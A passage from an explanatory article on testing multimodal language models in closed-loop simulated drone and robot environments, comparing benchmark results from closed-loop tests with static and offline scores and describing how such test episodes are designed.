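# Testing AI models in simulated drone and robot environments instead of on static tasks

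## What a closed-loop test is and how it differs from a static one

Closed-loop evaluation tests an AI model by letting it act. The evaluator gives the model a task in an environment, usually a simulated one. Each action changes the environment, and the model sees the result before it acts again. Roboticists have tested control software this way for many years. Evaluators now do the same with multimodal language models, which are general-purpose AI models that take text and images (sometimes video or sound) and write text, including commands for a drone or robot. Most tests of these models are still static. The evaluator shows the model a fixed image, video or document and grades one answer, which does not affect what the model sees next.

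In the static form of a sign-reading task, the model receives a photograph and the question "What does the sign in this photo say?" Somebody has already chosen the view and made sure that the letters are legible. In the closed-loop form, the model controls a drone and receives the instruction "Fly to the sign and report what it says." The sign may be only a few grey pixels in the first image. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one mission that starts too high up for the text to be legible. In the closed-loop task, the model has to find the sign, fly towards it, turn to face it, notice if it has overshot, and judge when the view is good enough before it can read the text, which is the only step the static task tests. *BEDI* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar task at sea, in which a drone must read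 a ship's hull number and may first have to move closer, zoom in or switch sensors.

### The loop, step by step

The standard description of such a task comes from decision theory, under the name "partially observable Markov decision process". Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use it for robots in general, and a slightly simplified version is enough here. Three relations repeat at every step t:

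oₜ = g(sₜ)
aₜ = π(o₀, a₀, …, oₜ)
sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The state sₜ is everything true of the drone and its surroundings at step t, including the drone's position and speed, the wind, where the sign stands and what is written on it. The model receives only an observation oₜ, typically a camera image, which the sensors (the function g) produce from the state and which omits most of it. The policy π is any rule or trained network that turns observations into actions. A language model serves as the policy when its prompt contains the instruction, the recent images and a list of its past actions. The action aₜ might be "fly 20 metres forward". The transition function f determines the next state from the current state and the action, often with some randomness. The horizon T is the maximum number of steps the evaluator allows.

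Suppose the drone starts 60 metres from the sign and the model sends it 20 metres forward. On the way, a gust pushes the drone two metres to the left. The next image shows the sign larger and off to the right, and a competent model turns the drone slightly before continuing. The model was not told about the gust, and it could detect the drift only because moving the drone gave it a new image.

A loop also needs a stopping rule. An episode is one complete attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or the time limit. *SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 870 simulated household tasks in which an episode ends when the model calls "stop" or reaches a set limit. In the simpler of two modes, the limit is 24, 36 or 48 calls for one, two or three subtasks, with a few more where a planned failure has to be repaired. An episode counts as a success only if the model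 has stopped and the simulator's final state meets every goal, regardless of what the model reports. The benchmark therefore also tests the model's decision to stop, which is hard to get right. Across the ten models evaluated, between 30% and 55% of failed episodes ended because the model stopped too early. A static task, such as a question about a photograph, doesn't test this decision because it ends as soon as the model answers.

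### Static, open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test falls between a static test and a closed-loop one, and evaluators easily confuse it with both. The model produces actions or a plan, but the evaluator either grades them against a record, such as what a human driver did next in stored footage, or carries them out without sending anything back to the model. In the street sign example, the evaluator would give the model a map, ask for the whole flight plan at once and fly it without giving the model any feedback.

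*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the AI company Anthropic that included both kinds of task, using a simulated four-legged robot. In one task, the model gets a top-down map of an L-shaped hallway but no camera, and must write all its movement commands before the robot moves. In another, the model orders a turn, sees in the next image that the robot has not turned far enough, and corrects it. Practice helped on a short course without a camera, but on a longer one, neither of two strong models from Anthropic's Claude family completed a single trial, even after twenty practice runs.

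The difference between an open and a closed loop is therefore whether the model receives feedback, not whether the environment reacts. The blind robot walks through a full physics simulation and may well hit a simulated wall, but the model that planned the route gets no information about the collision. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) surveys 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and predictive models. It counts a test as open-loop if it scores predictions on fixed inputs without executing them, and as closed-loop if it runs a policy in the environment with feedback and scores the outcome. A plan that the robot executes blind fits neither definition. Control engineers would call it open-loop because no feedback reaches the planner, and their convention is more useful for judging what a test can reveal.

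Feedback itself can make a measurable difference when nearly everything else is held constant. In simulation, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) compared two ways of rewording the instruction given to a vision-language-action model, a policy trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The instruction was reworded either once at the start or repeatedly as the scene changed. Repeated rewording did better and let the robot recover from disturbances in the middle of a task.

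"Closed-loop" and "simulated" are also separate properties. Guo and colleagues pair real aerial photographs, which are static, with virtual scenes in which the drone acts. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (2026), the Drone AI Team at NAVER Cloud has models fly by choosing among four actions, first in simulators and then with real drones, and the loop is closed in both. In a physical test, the real world supplies f and g. A simulator only approximates them, but it lets the evaluator start every model from exactly the same state, run many episodes in parallel and crash as often as necessary. Aljalbout and colleagues regard exact repetition as impossible with real robots, because their surroundings and hardware vary from run to run.

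### Why errors behave differently in a loop

A model that chooses wrongly 2% of the time scores 98% on average on a static test of 50 separate questions. If the 50 choices instead form a single task in which any wrong choice makes the attempt fail, the model's probability of success is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 100 choices, it is about 13%.

The result changes if the agent can repair its mistakes, even though its error rate stays the same. Suppose it still has a 2% chance of going off track at each step, but once off track, it has a 50% chance at each later step of getting back. Departures and returns balance when the share of time on track is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02), or about 96%. The agent reaches that balance within a few steps, so it also has about a 96% chance of being on track at step 50, when it matters.

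Without recovery, the agent spends an average of 19 steps off track in a 50-step task and 57 in a 100-step task, so doubling the task's length triples the number of steps off track. With recovery, the averages are about 2 and 4.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy trained to copy an expert can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps if it errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. For T = 50 and ε = 0.02, that bound is 50, or a mistake at every step. After one mistake, the policy may face situations that the expert's demonstrations never contained, where its error rate can be anything. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the policy's inability to recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues also show that mistakes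 grow only about linearly with T when the expert can return to a normal course within a few steps of wherever the policy has strayed and the policy keeps its error rate low in the states it reaches by itself.

A static test measures a model's errors on images that someone else selected, usually good ones. How a flight goes depends on the model's error rate on the views its own flying produces, including the bad views that follow a bad turn. The evaluator can collect those views only by letting the model fly.

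The 2% and the 50% are invented, and real errors are less regular. A model that misjudges a distance in one image will probably misjudge it in the next, because the two images look almost the same. Some mistakes, such as flying into a wall, can't be corrected. Measured recovery rates can also be far below 50%. Wei and colleagues injected failures into some of their tasks and returned only images, so after a slipped grasp, for example, the model had to notice from the images that the object was not in the gripper. Models that succeeded on fewer than 9% of tasks overall recovered from at most 12.5% of the failures they encountered. The best model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 42.1% of all tasks, compared with 95.4% for people. Recorded observations could not have exposed this weakness, because a recording doesn't show the consequences of the model's own mistakes.

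### The parts of a simulator

A simulator has to supply both the transition function and the sensors, and it usually does this with four components. The physics engine calculates forces, collisions and motion in small time steps, generally with simplifications such as perfectly rigid objects and idealized friction. The renderer draws what a camera would show from the current position. Sensor models produce the other readings, such as altitude, joint angles and contact forces, and may add noise or delay. The controller translates a command such as "20 metres forward" into rotor speeds or joint torques, which go back into the physics engine. An error in any one of these components can distort a test. For example, if the renderer draws lettering more sharply than a real camera would record it, signs are easier to read in the simulator than in reality.

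Three simulators recur in this research. MuJoCo is a physics engine for jointed bodies and their contacts, and Berman and colleagues used it for tasks as simple as balancing a pendulum. AirSim, which Microsoft originally developed, adds flight physics and cameras to scenes from the Unreal game engine, and many drone benchmarks run on it or on its descendant Cosys-AirSim. Isaac Sim is Nvidia's robot simulator. In *Ludi0.1* (2026), Ludo Robotics describes modeling a humanoid robot in it and finding policies that scored well in open-loop tests but failed the task in closed-loop tests.

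Some closed-loop tests don't need all four components. Wei and colleagues wanted to test decisions, not dexterity, so their software moves objects by rule instead of simulating the mechanics of grasping. The loop is still closed because the model's choices determine what it sees next.

### From navigation research to general-purpose models

Closed-loop testing is much older than the models now tested this way. In 2010, Ross and colleagues tested their method on a 3D racing game, where the policy had to steer a car from image features. The survey by Jena and colleagues covers 160 benchmarks from 2017 onward, with two from 2017 and 36 from 2024, the peak year. Of the 160, 113 score closed-loop task success, but the survey covers robotics and neighbouring fields, so that share doesn't measure how common such tests are for AI models in general. Navaratnarajah and colleagues trace one line of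 this work from following written directions through buildings in 2018 to household chores in 2020 and drone routes in 2023. Most of the systems in these tests were networks that researchers had trained for the specific task.

General-purpose models without such training were tested later. Guo and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT models and others as drone pilots in 2025, and *Embodied4C* (2025) combined question answering and closed-loop navigation in one benchmark for cars, drones and robot arms. By November 2026, general-purpose models were operating a full simulated humanoid. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model had five practice episodes per task, then faced ten new scenes with only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, including every toy piano and abacus episode. No model got any laundry into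 the washing machine.

Evaluators run closed-loop tests on models that already take hundreds of static tests partly because static scores may not predict how a model acts. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared how models rank on questions about traffic scenes with how they rank when driving in simulation, and found correlations between 0.42 and 0.66, where 1 would mean the same order. Safety behaviour may carry over even less reliably. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations as text and as a simulated robot's surroundings. The models nearly always behaved well in text. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate does not estimate how often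 it would happen in a home.

The other reason is that models are gaining access to real machines. In 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not connect to an off-the-shelf robot dog without human help. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks those teams had completed. In August 2026 Anthropic released a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which Fortune (2026) describes as a framework for connecting language models with equipment from microscopes to factory machinery. *Anthropic’s model allows AI agents to control physical devices* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company is starting with a group of laboratories and manufacturers, and wants to develop safety evaluations with its partners before making the standard open source.

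## What static scores miss about acting, and when they suffice

Closed-loop testing can capture how errors compound and measure abilities that static scores leave out, such as judging whether the last action worked. Static scores can still be useful because abilities tend to improve together from one model to the next, so a model that reads photographs well may also fly well. Several groups have run both kinds of test on the same models, and their results conflict.

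How good a static test has to be depends on what the evaluator uses it for. Someone choosing between models needs the test to rank them correctly. Someone deciding whether to let a model fly a drone at all needs to know how often it would succeed, which a correct ranking doesn't show. For example, static scores of 90, 80 and 70 correlate perfectly with success rates of 9%, 8% and 7%. A developer who wants to improve a model needs to know where it goes wrong. Most published comparisons report correlations across models, which indicate only how well the static test ranks them.

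### Locating a target and completing a mission

The sign-reading mission described earlier comes from MissionBench, a benchmark by Navaratnarajah and colleagues. It has 120 missions in five simulated environments, including a city, a forest and a savannah. In 57 missions the drone has to find and report information, such as a car's license plate. In 38 it has to get a good view of something, such as a burning ship. Another 16 involve landing, dropping a package or collecting a sample, and the last 9 are patrols along routes such as roads or coastlines. A human pilot flew every mission first to show that it was possible and to provide a reference. The median reference flight is 93 metres long, and the longest is over four kilometres.

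At each step the model receives up to three recent camera images and a list of its past actions. It replies with one of eight movements and a distance or angle, such as "forward 20 metres". It also draws a box around the relevant part of the image, explains its reasoning, adds anything it has to report and states whether the mission is finished. It has 20 steps, or 50 on a patrol. One step can cover up to a quarter of the distance from the start to the finishing position, so a direct route leaves steps to spare. The target is at least partly visible in the first image, so the missions test approaching it and choosing a viewpoint more than open-ended search.

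Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested 22 models on 30 of the missions, three times each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a success rate of 34.8%. Gemini Robotics 1.6 reached 32.2% and the open-weight Gemma-4-31B 26.7%, and none of the other 19 exceeded 10%. Three people who flew with a keyboard succeeded on 84.4% of missions. Two people who used the models' own interface, with the same images and typed commands, succeeded on 70.0%. So about 14 of the 50 points between the best model and the keyboard pilots seem to come from the interface. Both human groups were very small, and the models all predate those current at the end of 2026, so 34.8% isn't the highest score now possible.

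Navaratnarajah and colleagues tested whether perception in a single image could explain these results. They took the opening images of ten other missions and had each model draw a box around the target and estimate its distance. Box accuracy correlated at 0.463 with mission progress, which is roughly the share of the starting distance that the drone closed. Error in the distance estimates correlated at −0.315. Box accuracy therefore accounts for about 21% of the variance in progress between models, and distance error for about 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest distance error, 10.7 metres, but completed 3.3% of its missions. Gemini 2.5 Pro closed more than half the starting distance, although the boxes it drew hardly touched their targets.

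Each model's perception score is noisy because it rests on only ten images, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. With 22 models, a conventional 95% interval around 0.463 runs from about 0.05 to 0.74, and the interval around −0.315 includes zero. Five models also had almost no overlap between their boxes and the targets. For a model that flies as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, a mismatch in how it writes coordinates is a likelier cause than an inability to see the target. The test shows that this particular perception score would have been a poor way to choose a model for flying, but it doesn't settle how much single-image perception matters.

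A larger test of nearly the same idea produced a very different result. Wei and colleagues had ten models point at objects in identical images of simulated homes, each in its own pointing format. The models' accuracy ranged from 70.1% to 88.0%. In the matching closed-loop mode, where the models had to find the objects and point at them while doing household tasks, success rates ranged from 2.1% to 36.6%. The correlation between the two sets of published scores works out to about 0.94.

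An evaluator who relies on the pointing score could still badly misjudge a model. Four stronger models produce nearly all of the correlation between pointing and task completion. The other six pointed correctly 70% to 77% of the time and completed 2.1% to 3.3% of the tasks, and those that pointed better did not consistently complete more. RynnBrain11-9B, a model built for robots, scored close to the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B on pointing (77.1% against 80.5%), but Qwen3.8-27B completed more than five times as many tasks in the closed loop.

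### Removing the interaction from the same tasks

Comparisons like these change the task as well as the format. A cleaner experiment keeps the tasks and removes only the interaction, and *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) comes close. The models it tests play an assistant in a pair of smart glasses. The assistant has no body. It sees what a simulated person sees and gives advice in plain language, and another language model plays the person who follows the advice. The 120 tasks fall into six families of 20, and software determines success from where the objects end up. In one task, a new laboratory worker has to put away 14 chemical bottles and clear up broken glass.

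For the static version, Wang and colleagues used the same scenes and recordings but stopped each one just before the assistant had to answer or decide. The model saw a fixed series of images with one short question and gave one answer. It couldn't ask for another view or correct itself. A separate language model compared the meaning of the answer with a reference. In one interactive task, the assistant has to get the person to fetch two bottles of coconut milk. The corresponding static question is where the bottles are, and the correct answer is that one is in the kitchen refrigerator and the other on a table in the garden.

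Eight models took both versions. The averages below are calculated from their published scores.

| Task family | What the static version requires | Static | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The next useful instruction | 43.8% | 12.5% |
| Planning | A complete plan | 48.1% | 18.8% |
| Accessibility | The next instruction for a blind or low-vision user | 52.5% | 31.3% |
| Decision | An answer or a choice | 65.0% | 60.6% |
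| Prevention | Whether to stop the user, and why | 67.5% | 28.1% |
| Finding | Where an object is | 46.9% | 26.3% |
| All tasks | | 54.0% | 29.6% |

Freezing the tasks into static questions raised scores by 24 points on average, but the increase varied widely by task type. Scores on Decision tasks rose by only about four points. These tasks often require a single judgement, such as which of two suppliers is cheaper for an order of 40 filters, and once the model has judged correctly there is little left to get wrong. Scores on Prevention tasks rose the most, by 39 points. The static question prompts the model to look for a mistake. In the interactive version, the model has to notice the open refrigerator without a prompt and warn the person before they leave the house.

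Part of the increase comes from differences between the tests themselves. A static Guidance question requires one good instruction, while the interactive task requires all of them to be good, so the static score would be higher even if the model understood every moment equally well in both versions. The grading also differs, since the static version is graded on the meaning of an answer and the interactive version on the final position of objects. However, Wang and colleagues counted a static item as a failure if its images didn't hold enough evidence to answer it, which made the increase smaller.

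Models also pass different tasks in the two versions. Wang and colleagues report that models passed a large group of tasks only in static form and another large group only interactively. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model in both versions, passed 74 static tasks and 50 interactive ones. The published pass rates for each task family imply that it failed the interactive version of at least 27 tasks it passed in static form, and the static version of at least 3 it passed interactively. Those 3 are Decision tasks, where it scored 85% interactively and 70% on frozen images. Interaction can make a task easier because a live assistant may ask the person to turn a package over or step closer, and Wang and colleagues saw models do this without prompting.

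The eight models' overall scores on the static and interactive versions correlate at about 0.53. Claude Opus 4.8 came last in the static version by more than 11 points but beat two other models in the interactive one. Each model took the static test only once, so some of the difference in ranking is due to chance. The simulated person seems to be a smaller problem. When three real people replaced it on 36 of the tasks, the average pass rates of four assistants changed by at most 6.5 points.

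A test can also let the scene change by itself without giving the model any feedback. In an early example, *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025) gave eight language models 500 grid maps of a room on fire and asked for a path to safety. GPT-4 found a usable path on 74.8% of the maps when the fire stayed in place and on 8.8% when it spread. GPT-4o-mini fell from 80.8% to 12.0%. The other six models scored below 2% in both conditions, so the finding depends on two models that are now old. Zhu and colleagues also kept only maps where the spreading fire changed the length of the best route.

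FD-Bench is an open-loop test, in which the models wrote their whole path before taking a step. A model that could look again after each move would not need to predict the fire so far ahead. The collapse is evidence that scores on static scenes overstate how well those models planned in changing ones, but it doesn't show how well they would have used feedback.

### Observing, judging and recovering

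SCOPER, a household benchmark from Wei and colleagues, is suited to finding out what, if anything, static scores miss. Its software carries out every model's commands in the same way, apart from planned failures, so poor motor control can't explain a low score.

Wei and colleagues first replaced every image with a black one. GPT-6 Astra still carried out 41.5% of the actions in the reference solution, compared with 70.5% when it could see. Its success rate fell from 42.1% to 6.1%, and no model exceeded 7.4% without images. A model can evidently infer much of a procedure from the instruction alone. If told to clean the dishes, it can infer that it should go to the kitchen and find them, but not which ones are dirty. A blind model could therefore get a good part of the marks on any static test that grades a written plan.

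Wei and colleagues then gave the models true information that the models would normally have to work out from the images. Telling them the true state of every visible object raised success rates by 2.1 to 3.6 percentage points. Telling them whether their last action had worked raised success rates by 6.8 to 12.4 points, at least three times as much for every model. Wei and colleagues caution that this doesn't rank the two abilities, because information about the last action bears more directly on what to do next. But questions about a single image can't test whether a model can judge if its action worked, because the model has to compare the scene before and after something it did itself.

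The test of recovery used 180 of the tasks, each with a twin that was identical except that the planned failure never happened. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 72.8% of the twins and 59.6% of the tasks with failures. Every model scored lower on the tasks with failures, by 2.2 to 13.1 points. The drop was small for the weakest models mainly because their success rates were already low on the twins.

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that mattered in each failed episode, and for every model between 70% and 86% of these were errors of perception or memory. Navaratnarajah and colleagues, by contrast, think perception is unlikely to be the main bottleneck. The two groups probably mean different things by perception. Finding a ship in the opening image of a mission is a different ability from noticing in the thirtieth image that a drawer is still half open, or remembering that someone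 has moved the keys since the tenth. The test with ten images covers only the first ability.

Models with similar static abilities can also fail in different ways. In MissionBench, drifting or flying back and forth until steps ran out made up 36.6% of GPT-5.4's failure breakdown and 6.7% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Gemini 3 Flash more often reached the right area and then identified the wrong object, reported the wrong detail or failed to finish. Its oracle success rate was 20.2%, but its true success rate was 7.9%. A developer would need to fix different problems in the two models, and a score for drawing boxes doesn't show this difference.

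Even when questions concern a task a model has just attempted, its answers are a weak guide to whether it can complete such tasks. In *Embodied-BenchForge*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to write 220 simulated household tasks and followed each attempt with a question about what had happened in it. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 55.9% of the questions correctly but completed 5.0% of the tasks. Two other models answered about half the questions correctly and completed no tasks. GPT-5.5, the best model, nearly matched people on the questions (73.6% against 74.1%) but completed fewer of the tasks (83.2% against 97.7%).

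### Offline scores that kept the order

The same study also contains evidence for static testing. Jiang and colleagues built six sets of questions about recorded scenes, from household robots to aerial photographs. Six of the models they tested, those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, ranked in exactly the same order on these questions as on the interactive tasks, but the gaps between them differed. GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4-Nano by 57.7 to 43.0 on the questions and by 83.2% to 20.5% on the tasks.

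Wei and colleagues found similar agreement with recordings from real robots. They had each model predict the next command at 2,387 decision points from 200 demonstrations, always giving it the correct history up to that point, so it never had to deal with its own mistakes. The resulting ranking of ten models agreed with their closed-loop ranking at a Kendall's tau of 0.87, meaning that about 42 of the 45 pairs were in the same order.

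*VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for an offline test. A model receives three images of a simulated kitchen, an instruction and the starting position of a robot arm. It must write the entire movement at once, as 36 points in space with the gripper's orientation at each and the moments when the gripper opens, closes or makes contact. Software checks each stage of the plan without carrying it out, for instance whether the gripper would close on the pan's handle before the arm carries the pan to the sink. It then calculates the joint angles the arm would need and checks how closely the arm could follow the path and whether it would hit the furniture.

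Each stage earns a task score for being in the right place at the right time, and the robot checks scale most of it:

stage score = task score × (0.1 + 0.9 × tracking × collision)

Tracking and collision scores range from 0 to 1 here, and a serious failure on either cuts a stage's score to a tenth of its task score. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol planned the correct turn of a sink spout and earned all 100 task points, but the arm could not follow the path closely enough, so the score fell to 10.

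Chen and colleagues scored nine models this way and ran six of them in a closed loop on the same 50 tasks. In the loop, each model gave instructions to π0.5, a vision-language-action model that moved the arm, and could revise them as new images came in.

| Model | Offline score (0–100) | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.3 | 44% |
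| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.6 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.3 | 32% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.5 | 28% |
| π0.5 with the instruction alone | – | 42% |

The six models are in the same order in both columns, and the Pearson correlation is 0.93. If the two tests were unrelated, the orders would match once in 720 tries, so there is clearly a real relationship. Its strength is much less certain, because with six models a 95% interval around 0.93 stretches from about 0.48 to 0.99. Astra and Sol are two tasks out of 50 apart in the closed loop, and another run could easily reverse their order. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest offline score of all nine models at 54.7, was not among the six.

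The last row of the table shows that π0.5 solved 21 of the 50 tasks with only the instruction, more than it solved when Qwen, DeepSeek or Luna directed it. Of Luna's 14 successes, 13 were on tasks that π0.5 could do unaided. For the lowest-scoring models, the closed-loop column may therefore partly measure how much their directions interfere with a capable policy. The shared executor also narrows the range of scores. Luna's offline score is about an eighth of Astra's, but its success rate is almost half of Astra's.

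The offline score only weakly predicts success on individual tasks. When one model succeeded at a task and another failed, the successful one had the higher offline score in 62% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Luna scored 0.6 out of 100 for its plan to move an onion from a plate to a pan, but π0.5 still moved the onion in the closed loop. Astra scored 99.6 for placing a piece of cake in a mixer bowl, but during the actual run the cake slipped out of the gripper and landed beside the bowl.

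This test most likely predicted the order so much better than drawing boxes in MissionBench because its items contain most of the action. The model has to commit to exact positions, a sequence and a path that a particular arm can follow, which is much closer to doing the task than answering a question about it. The test is still open-loop, and it needs calibrated cameras, a full geometric model of the scene and rules for every stage of every task. Chen and colleagues also chose tasks that they could judge by geometry, without simulating contact. The test omits friction, slipping, hidden objects and recovery from a failed grasp. These omissions matter little for tasks whose difficulty lies mostly in the initial plan.

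The offline test uses far fewer tokens and much less time than the closed loop, though the raw token ratio overstates the difference. For GPT-6.1 Sol on 20 tasks, the offline test used about 12,000 tokens per task and the closed loop 14 million, a ratio of about 1,200. But a closed loop repeatedly sends the model much the same history, and 97% of its input was cached text and images from that history. Excluding cached input, the offline test used 11,420 tokens per task and the closed loop 418,774, a ratio of 37. On a laptop, the offline test took 1.7 minutes per task and the closed loop 16.8.

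Closed-loop testing isn't always expensive. Navaratnarajah and colleagues put the cost of all 90 MissionBench test flights at $57 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $72 for Claude Opus 4.6, or less than a dollar a flight. Most of their missions allow 20 steps, while the kitchen tasks averaged 85 requests to the model. An offline substitute saves the most on long episodes with many retries, but feedback also has the most opportunity to change the outcome in those episodes.

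### When a static test is enough

A static test is enough when the outcome depends on a single judgement and the model's view in use will be as good as its view in the test. If a human pilot flies the drone and the model only reads a sign, photographs can measure the right ability, as long as they come from similar flights and include blurred and badly framed shots. The near-equal scores on Decision tasks in InteractiveWorld support this. A static test is not enough when the model must decide when to speak, as in the Prevention tasks, even though each warning is only a sentence long.

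Static tests can also screen a large field of models. In the three comparisons where static and interactive tests ranked models in almost the same order, the models ranged from very weak to strong. The correlation was 0.53 among the eight models in InteractiveWorld, whose interactive scores all fell within a 22-point range, and it was similar in the driving comparison in *DriveHierarchy*. Models that an evaluator would consider for the same job usually have similar scores. Even in VRBench, offline scores don't clearly separate the two leaders, since the 95% interval for the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra runs from 7 points in Astra's favour to 10 in Fable's.

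The test items should also require the same kind of output as the job, which for a robot means positions and commands instead of descriptions. Running them once with black images, as Wei and colleagues did in their closed-loop tasks, is useful because any marks the model still earns come from the instruction and not from the scene. A low score on a narrow item isn't enough to rule a model out, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's misplaced boxes show.

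Evaluators still have to run the closed loop at least once, on the same kind of task and with more than six models, to establish that the offline score predicts closed-loop performance. That check also goes out of date, because a new executor can carry out plans that the old one could not, and a change to the software around the model can alter its behaviour in ways that next-step accuracy doesn't measure. Wei and colleagues added memory and outcome checks to Qwen3.8-27B, which made it more careful about stopping. Without a limit on exploration, however, it used up its whole budget in 56.1% of episodes, and an offline test that scores one decision at a time doesn't penalise such hesitation.

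No offline score in these studies can replace a measured success rate. A pointing accuracy of 70% accompanied a success rate of 2.5%, while an offline score of 6.5 accompanied a success rate of 28%, so offline scores can overstate or understate success. Evaluators have to let a model act if they need its success rate or need to know whether it stops at the right time and recovers from mistakes. When there are many candidate models, it makes sense to score them all offline and run closed-loop tests on those that the offline scores can't separate. At MissionBench's prices, flying both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through the 30 test missions three times costs about $129 in total.

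## Turning a task into simulated episodes

A static test might show a model a photograph of a roof with several shingles missing beside the chimney and ask whether the roof is damaged. To turn this question into a drone inspection, an evaluator chooses the skill to test, the instruction, the scene, the starting state, the legal actions and their effects, and the step budget, usually in that order. The evaluator then checks that a person can do the task.

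### The skill and the instruction

The photograph tests whether a model recognizes missing shingles. An inspection can also test whether it finds a useful view, covers the whole roof and stops at the right time. BEDI, a drone benchmark by Guo and colleagues, divides such work into five skills: recognizing objects, judging their direction and distance, controlling motion, using tools and planning. In a roof inspection, the model would use these skills to spot the missing shingles, tell which slope they are on, choose the next movement, operate the zoom and visit the slopes in a sensible order. The five skills don't include keeping the drone steady, so an autopilot can handle that.

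BEDI tests the skills separately on real drone photographs, with 2,740 perception questions on 154 images and 357 decision questions on 30 images. It combines the skills in three virtual settings: a cargo port, a burning building and a road with a moving vehicle. A model can attempt the port mission as a whole or one stage at a time, with the result of the previous stage supplied. A staged roof inspection would likewise show whether a model fails because it can't reach the far slope or because it doesn't recognize the damage there. In the whole port mission, human graders gave GPT-4o 93.3 out of 100 for perception and 84.1 for decisions, but it took an average of 9.8 steps when about five would have been enough. QwenVL-Max scored 70.0 for perception and 30.8 for decisions, and used all 25 of its steps every time. Both models are now old, and each made only five attempts.

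The instruction could be "Inspect the roof of the brick house and report the type and location of any damage." Mentioning the chimney would give away the location. *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek et al., 2025) measured the effect of such a hint in simulated forests and cities, where a drone had to find whatever looked out of place, such as a giraffe in a street. Naming the object raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 35.5% to 46.5%.

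The instruction also has to define the form of the answer, and the drone needs the sensors to answer in that form. For example, it needs a compass if the roof report has to name the north slope. Guo and colleagues asked for directions as positions on a clock face, but some models answered "southeast" or "left" instead. One of them, LLaVA-OneVision, scored 0.55% on these questions, which is a poor measure of how well it can judge direction.

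### The scene and the starting view

The damage has to be too small to recognize from the starting point but clear from close up. Suppose a gap in the shingles is 40 cm wide, and the camera has a 90-degree field of view and takes images 1,000 pixels across. At a distance of d metres, the image covers a width of 2d metres, so the gap is 200/d pixels wide. That is 5 pixels at 40 metres and 40 pixels at 5 metres. The roof therefore has to look convincing from 5 metres away, and it may not in a city model designed for high-altitude views.

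*ActiveFly-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of starting view that hide the answer: something blocks the target, the drone faces it from the wrong side, it lies at the edge of the image, or it is too far away, as in the sign-reading mission from Navaratnarajah and colleagues. To find missing shingles on the far slope of the roof, the model has to fly around the house, whereas it only has to fly forward if the gap is visible but distant.

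To check whether a starting view gives away the answer, an evaluator can ask models the question without letting them move. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen the question and the first image, and discarded every item that all three answered correctly. This rule is lenient because it keeps items that two of the three models can answer, but human reviewers then removed more questions that didn't require movement.

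Even so, models often answered correctly without reaching the intended view. In one pairing, GPT-5.4 planned and answered while OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, flew the drone. GPT-5.4 answered 71.0% of the questions correctly, but only 18.9% of attempts also had the right plan and took the drone through the target position. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to models working out the answer from other views along the way, though models could also have guessed because the questions were multiple-choice. In the roof example, the evaluator could accept a report only if the drone had taken an image in which the gap was, for example, at least 30 pixels wide.

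The starting state also determines whether an episode tests inspection or search. In the easier FlySearch set, the target is in the first image, though it may be too far away to make out. In the harder set, it may be behind a building.

| | Target in first view (city) | Target possibly hidden (city) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 6.5% |

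The harder set also starts the drone higher and varies the light, but it allows 20 actions instead of 10 and supplies a picture of the kind of object to find. Pardyl and colleagues attribute most of the models' sharp drop in performance to a lack of systematic search, since people began following the streets while the models wandered. A roof inspection that starts three streets away would mostly measure how well a model searches, so a low score would be weak evidence of how well it inspects roofs.

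### Actions and their consequences

The simulator needs a rule for what each command changes, including when the command is a mistake. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of converting emergency procedures from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180, into 73 tasks. The model acts as copilot and operates the aircraft's systems through text commands, without camera images, while the captain is assumed to fly.

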